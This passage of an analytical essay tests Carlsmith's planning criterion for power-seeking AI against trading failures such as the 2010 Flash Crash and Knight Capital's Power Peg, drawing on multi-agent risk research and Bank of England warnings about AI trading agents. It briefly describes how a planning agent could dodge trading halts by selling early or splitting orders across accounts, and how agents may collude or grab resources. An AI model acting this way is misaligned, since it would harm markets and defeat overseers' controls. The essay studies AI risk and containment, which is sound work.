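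The same reasoning applies to rising prices. According to Aldridge and Krawciw, Dou has also simulated speculators that learn and have explicit planning modules. In markets where many other investors buy because prices have risen, these speculators learned strategies that create bubbles and profit from them. A planner can buy first, wait for the trend-followers to push the price up, and then sell to them. This is the most direct evidence that planning can make a market more fragile, though it comes from a simulation and depends on having enough trend-followers to exploit.

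### Agentic trading in late 2026

Robinhood, an American brokerage popular with small investors, had reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena. If each account held as much as a simulated agent ($30,000), together they would hold $4.5 billion, slightly more than what the mutual fund company sold in 2010. Real accounts may be much smaller, and they would have to hold the same asset and sell it at the same time to have a comparable effect. The simulated market is also only about as deep as the market for a thinly traded stock, so a few hundred agents would not have the same effect on a large company's shares.

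The Bank of England has become more worried about AI in financial markets over the past year. Jonathan Hall is an outside member of its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in these markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By April 2026 the Bank was running simulations to test for herding by AI agents (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

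Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, suggested in June that agentic AI might need its own rules, Seers reports in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*. She thought it was unrealistic to rely on a person to approve everything an agent does. According to the speech text published by the BIS, the Bank is working with Germany's central bank and others to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding.

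Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in a speech called "Principals and Agents" (Bank of England, *Speeches*). He warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). Later that month the committee considered what might happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across firms, as Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported.

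Two years earlier, Hall had raised a more specific worry, that neural networks "could learn the value of actively amplifying an external shock" (quoted in Reuters, 2024). A network that did this would be acting like the trader who sells ahead of the fund, although it could have learned to do so by trial and error, without looking ahead when it trades. These warnings are about what could happen, not about a crash that AI agents have already caused.

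### Does planning decide whether a market crashes?

Wang and Saxena repeated their simulation of the large crash with different settings. The results below are for 400 agents and use DeepSeek's probabilities except where the models are mixed.

| Setting | Fall without agents | Fall with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 9.2% | 17.3% |
| A decision every minute instead of every four | 9.2% | 35.9% |
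| Half as much buying by value traders | 18.4% | 31.6% |
| Twice as much buying by value traders | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| Agents decide at different intervals, from 1 to 10 minutes | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Equal mix of the three models | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Each sale split into four orders | 9.2% | 11.2% |

None of these changes makes the agents better or worse at planning, yet the price fall with agents ranges from 8.6% to 35.9%. The size of the fall depends on how fast the agents sell, how similar they are and how much money is available for buying. The same factors made crashes more or less severe in simulations of simpler programs.

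The comparison cannot show that planning makes no difference, because the researchers never gave the agents more foresight while holding everything else constant. But crashes occur in simulations without any planners, and foresight can calm a market or destabilise it, depending on each trader's debts, cash and expectations of the others. So whether the traders plan is a poor guide to whether their market will crash. For interaction failures, it is more useful to know how fast and how similar the traders are, and what limits apply to their orders.

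Planning may matter more for whether safeguards work. The algorithms of 2010 and 2012 did nothing to avoid being stopped. A planner that expected to profit from a crash would have a reason to sell just before a halt, or to split its orders across several accounts so that none reached a limit. The agents in the simulation could not do either, so the simulation doesn't test how well the same controls would work against a planner.

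## Does the criterion claim to cover failures like these?

Carlsmith does not claim that only planning systems are dangerous, so the trading failures do not refute the agentic planning criterion. They are a better test of his reason for setting other systems aside, which is that people should be able to contain a system that does not seek power. That reasoning works well for trading programs, but less well for programs that copy themselves, act too fast for anyone to stop, or do work that people have come to depend on.

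### The counterexample as an argument

The objection to the criterion can take this form:

1. Some of the trading programs of 2010 and 2012 did not plan.
2. Those programs did great harm.
3. So AI systems that do not plan can do great harm.
4. If the agentic planning criterion is right, only AI systems that plan can do great harm.
5. So the criterion is wrong.

The conclusion follows from the earlier steps, so anyone who rejects it has to reject step 1, 2 or 4.

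Step 1 is true because it requires only one example, and the Power Peg program sent its orders in a loop without comparing outcomes. It therefore doesn't matter here that the high-frequency traders' code is secret.

Step 2 is true if "great harm" means harm severe enough to end a large firm's independence, as Power Peg's did. Neither failure did lasting damage close to the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise.

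A modern program that had learned to turn market data straight into orders could run out of control in the same way as Power Peg. It would therefore not help a defender of the criterion much to reply that Power Peg was too crude to count as AI.

Step 4 is the weak point. Carlsmith never states it, and whether he must accept it depends on what he uses the criterion for.

### Three claims about planning

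A critic could have any of three claims in mind at step 4.

| Name | Claim | Do the trading cases refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm claim | Every AI system that can do great harm plans | Yes |
| Catastrophe claim | Every AI system that could cause an existential catastrophe plans | Only with further premises |
| Power-seeking claim | Every AI system that seeks power because power helps it reach its objectives plans | No |

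Power Peg refutes the harm claim, but Carlsmith would not defend that claim. He describes an AI system that controls an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a problem with its objectives makes it supply only one during certain storms. He accepts that this could be very harmful, but he sees no threat to humanity's whole future because the system isn't trying to hack into more computers or stop people from removing it.

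To refute the catastrophe claim, a critic must also argue that people will connect a program like Power Peg to something far more powerful than a broker's account, that it could do its damage before anyone stopped it, and that the damage would be permanent. Knight's accident makes it more believable that people would be too slow to stop such a program, but it is not evidence that anyone will give one enough power to end civilisation.

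Kahn's doomsday machine meets all these conditions in theory. It refutes the catastrophe claim if "could" covers anything that people are able to build, but it doesn't show that such a machine is likely. Carlsmith makes a more modest claim, calling power-seeking "the most salient route to existential catastrophe from unintended AI behavior". His topic is unintended behavior, so a doomsday machine that fired because of a faulty sensor would fall within it, but one that fired after five real nuclear explosions would not, because it would be doing what its designers intended.

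These failures don't contradict the power-seeking claim, because none of the trading programs sought power. Power Peg built up more than $6 billion in positions, but only as a by-product of its orders, and it did not use them for anything.

One of Carlsmith's own examples is a better test of this claim. OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, but didn't directly reward either team for using the objects. Both teams still learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. The hiders even locked up ramps they had no use for, because the seekers could use them to get past the hiders' defences.

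Carlsmith thinks it is unclear how much planning the hide-and-seek players did. If they only mapped what they saw to an action, they gained control of resources without planning, because training had reinforced whatever worked. In a footnote, he outlines a version of his argument that relies on how trained behaviour carries over to new situations and does not mention planning. He thinks the argument is strongest when it includes planning, but a critic of the power-seeking claim would still do better to start from hide-and-seek than from the Flash Crash.

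Carlsmith argues that systems which plan, understand how power works and have problematic objectives will tend to seek power. A harmful system that doesn't plan is not a counterexample to this claim, just as a sober driver's crash doesn't contradict the claim that drunk drivers tend to crash.

### Why Carlsmith expects people to contain other systems

Carlsmith describes his subject as "a very specific type of worry". He says there are many other reasons to worry about AI, including other ways it could cause an existential catastrophe. He also expects any planning systems to exist alongside many systems that don't plan, some of which may have large effects on the world.

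He concentrates on power-seeking because he thinks other failures are easier to contain. A plane crash or a nuclear meltdown does what he calls "passive" damage, which does not resist cleanup. An AI system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it will not try to keep that power when people step in. He argues that this makes it much harder to see why people would fail to "notice, contain, and correct the problem" before it threatened humanity's future.

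Knight's accident fits this description. Power Peg had only the firm's money and credit to trade with, and it did not resist being stopped.

The claim that harm depends on existing power has an important exception, which Carlsmith mentions in a footnote. He says pathogens and computer viruses are better analogies for power-seeking AI than nuclear contamination is, because they copy themselves, though they lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence. But a program can spread without intelligence. If a computer worm and each of its copies make one new copy every minute, there will be over a million after 20 minutes. The worm began with one computer, so its initial power was a very poor guide to the harm it could do.

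### Speed, dependence and competition

Containment also takes time. It succeeds only if

time to notice + time to find the cause + time to stop it < time until the damage is permanent.

Knight's staff were slowest at the second step. By the time the orders stopped, the damage was permanent for the firm but not for the rest of the market.

The exchange did better in 2010 because its five-second pause was automatic, so nobody had to notice or understand the crash first. Containing a fast system therefore depends less on whether the program resists than on whether somebody has installed a halt in advance.

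Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose work Carlsmith builds on, drew similar lessons from the Flash Crash in *Superintelligence* (2014). He used it to illustrate the need for safety measures that work without human supervision. He also took it to show that simple parts can interact in unexpected ways, and that a program will keep following an instruction after the assumption behind it has failed, such as the assumption that high volume means plenty of liquidity. These are lessons about controlling automated systems in general, and Bostrom did not present the trading programs as power-seekers.

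Even when people have time to stop a system, they may not want to. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) points out that stopping an AI agent may be difficult if doing so would cause cascading failures or put its user at a competitive disadvantage. It also warns that whole societies could come to depend on such agents for government services or infrastructure.

Suppose AI agents run a country's payment system and start sending one payment in a thousand to the wrong account. The agents don't resist being switched off, but switching them off would also stop the other 999 in every thousand, including wages and payments for food. If nobody can still run the system by hand, the government may decide to keep the agents running.

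In the second collapse of 2010, the shutdowns that protected each firm made the wider problem worse, which shows that stopping can cause harm.

Competition can also keep a dangerous system running. Suppose ten firms each earn $1 million a day from a trading agent, and each agent adds a 0.01% daily chance of a crash that would cost the ten firms $20 billion in total. Each agent's expected cost is $2 million a day, but its owner bears only a tenth of that, or $200,000. Every firm therefore gains $800,000 a day by keeping its own agent running, whatever the others do. But when all ten agents run, each firm's expected loss from crashes is $2 million a day, twice what it earns.

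Carlsmith discusses this kind of pressure at length, but as a reason people might deploy power-seeking systems. He compares it to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to pay attention at high levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet the problem has continued to grow. The comparison also counts against his argument about containment, because the many people who profit from power stations or depend on them can resist containment, even though the stations themselves do not plan or resist.

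Carlsmith notes that competition doesn't always make an industry careless. Drug companies compete hard, but regulation, legal liability and market forces have kept them from a race to the bottom on safety. The same could happen with trading agents or payment systems.

Speed, dependence and competition all weaken the inference from "the system will not resist" to "people will stop it". But they don't explain how a system that doesn't plan would get enough power to threaten humanity. Unless it can copy itself, people would have to give it that power, perhaps gradually and without any one person deciding to.

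### Harm with no single culprit

Several researchers think that AI could do catastrophic harm in this way, through many systems and many decisions. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) include the 2010 crash as a case study. They distinguish three ways in which groups of AI agents can fail, depending on the agents' goals: agents with the same goal may miscoordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. They also list seven risk factors that can lead to such failures, and they classify the crash under two of these, network effects and destabilising dynamics, but under none of the three failures. This seems right, because the programs' goals mattered less in the crash than how they reacted to one another.

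They also ran an experiment in which agents with the same goal failed together. They trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. In 40 simulated encounters, the two models failed to clear a path 31 times. Models without this training failed only twice. Each trained model had learned its own rule, and the failures came from combining models with conflicting rules.

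Hammond and colleagues conclude that making each AI system act on its user's wishes is not enough for safety. Capable agents could be aligned in this sense, and have very similar objectives, and still together cause a disaster. Carlsmith notes that the AI researcher Andrew Critch wants the field to focus on cases where many people delegate to many AI systems. Carlsmith disagrees, saying without further argument that he would feel substantially better about the future if people could solve the problem for a single system and its designers.

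The disagreement is about how much danger would remain if every AI system did what its users wanted. The Flash Crash shows that some would, since many of the programs in it worked as their owners had intended. But we can't tell from a crash that reversed within half an hour whether the remaining danger would be existential. Hammond and colleagues focus on advanced agents rather than simple programs because they expect the effects to be most severe when systems are more autonomous and powerful.

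Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, consider the conditions in which people use AI systems, not just the systems. Analysts usually sort AI risks into accidents and misuse. According to GovAI's summary of the paper, some risks fit neither group, such as the possibility that AI could destabilise nuclear deterrence. Structural analysis examines how a technology changes people's incentives, for instance by forcing them to choose between safety and performance. Applied to the 2010 flash crash, it would focus on why the market relied so heavily on firms that could hold only a few thousand contracts between them, and whether those firms' programs planned would be a secondary question.

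Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable for them. When no unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily responsible for creating the technology, they call the problem diffusion of responsibility. Knight's loss was too small for their scheme, but the SEC could fine one firm for it, whereas regulators had to explain the 2010 crash through the actions of many firms. Diffusion of responsibility makes containment harder, because each firm can reasonably say that its own program is not the problem.

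The philosopher Toby Ord, whose definition of existential catastrophe Carlsmith uses, thinks of it as a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that smaller harms could also cause one by accumulating until they pass a critical threshold. People usually discuss these harms as ethical or social problems, not existential ones.

Carlsmith can accept much of this. His fifth premise is about power-seeking in aggregate, and he says that many uncoordinated systems could together cause a catastrophe that none of them caused alone. The main difference is that Carlsmith considers how power-seeking accumulates, while Kasirzadeh considers how many kinds of harm do, including harm from systems that never seek power.

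Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, calls the Flash Crash a historical precedent for gradual loss of control, in which AI becomes so deeply embedded in society that people lose their autonomy. The market collapsed in minutes, but the move to automated trading that made this possible had taken years. Chin acknowledges that no one died or lost their autonomy because of the crash.

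The comparison is useful as a warning that slow adoption can lead to sudden failure. It is a weak precedent for losing control, because people regained control within minutes and were working on new safeguards within two weeks. The harm led to repairs instead of accumulating. In Chin's main scenario, AI displaces human workers until they can't afford what they need to live, which has little to do with a cascade of sell orders. The closest parallel may be the aftermath, when regulators made automated trading safer but did not try to end it. By then, returning to manual trading would have been very disruptive.

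### Keep the criterion, widen it or add another

One response to the trading cases is to keep the criterion and treat it as a limit on the scope of Carlsmith's argument. The planning condition picks out the systems for which it makes sense to argue that power would be useful and that the system could recognise this. Carlsmith accepts that people could talk about AI systems that cause catastrophes without mentioning planning or objectives. But they would then need some other reason to expect such behaviour, and he thinks the usefulness of power is the strongest reason available.

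The drawback is that readers may assume AI is dangerous only in the ways the argument covers. Carlsmith's estimate of more than 10% covers only catastrophes from power-seeking. If that risk were exactly 10%, and other AI failures carried an independent 2% risk of catastrophe, the total would be 11.8%. A regulator who used the criterion to decide which programs to inspect would make a worse mistake, because it would have exempted Power Peg from inspection.

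Another response is to widen the criterion until it includes the trading programs. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) use "agent" for any active piece of software with a function, from a heating controller to a self-driving car. This suits their study of how systems affect one another, since a simple controller can help to cause a blackout. It would not work for Carlsmith's argument, because nobody has reason to think that a heating controller will discover that power is useful. A criterion that included one would no longer support any conclusion about power-seeking.

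Carlsmith considers widening the criterion in a different way, by dropping the question of objectives and covering all catastrophic behaviour. He finds this too broad, because not all catastrophic behaviour can grow the way power-seeking can. He also finds it too narrow, because an act of power-seeking may matter without being catastrophic by itself.

A more promising option is to make the criterion a matter of degree. Chan and colleagues assess how much of a system's behaviour people leave unspecified in advance, how goal-directed it is, how directly it affects the world and how long-term its goals can be. Power Peg would score high on direct effects and low on the other three. These scores help explain how it could be dangerous without planning, but they don't clearly determine which systems an argument covers.

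The remaining response is to keep the criterion for power-seeking and add a second one for tightly coupled systems. A reasonable version would cover any group of automated systems that react to one another faster than people can intervene, together control enough to cause a catastrophe, and have effects nobody could reliably halt or reverse. It would apply to the whole group, so nobody would need to decide whether any member planned. Two armies with automated weapons might meet this second criterion, but the stock market of 2010 would not, because exchanges could halt trading and cancel trades.

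This approach leads to practical remedies. Hammond and colleagues suggest enforced pauses, limits on how many agents interact, and rules that stagger updates so that the agents don't all change at once. Chin recommends safety engineering methods that examine the links between parts as well as the parts themselves.

It also draws attention to who can act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides deployments of language-model agents into three tiers. In the first, one organisation governs all the agents. In the second, several organisations share a set of rules, and in the third, the agents meet in an open environment with no central authority. Knight's router was like the first tier, because the firm could have fixed the whole problem itself. The stock market was like the second, and a war between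 automated weapons would resemble the third. Reid and colleagues find that the more open a deployment is, the harder it is for any one organisation to apply the available controls on its own.

The main weakness of a second criterion is that it lacks an equivalent of Carlsmith's general reason to expect that a planner with bad objectives will try to gain power. Tight coupling explains how a failure can spread, but not why it should keep spreading until humanity can't recover. Many cascades stop when the sell orders, the ammunition or the fuel runs out. The criterion would also cover dangers that have little to do with AI, such as the rule-based selling in 1987, much of which people carried out by hand.

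Adding a second criterion is still better than widening the first, because it leaves Carlsmith's argument intact and covers failures like the Flash Crash separately. But anyone who uses the second criterion to argue for existential risk has to show, for each group of systems, what those systems control and why nobody could stop them in time.
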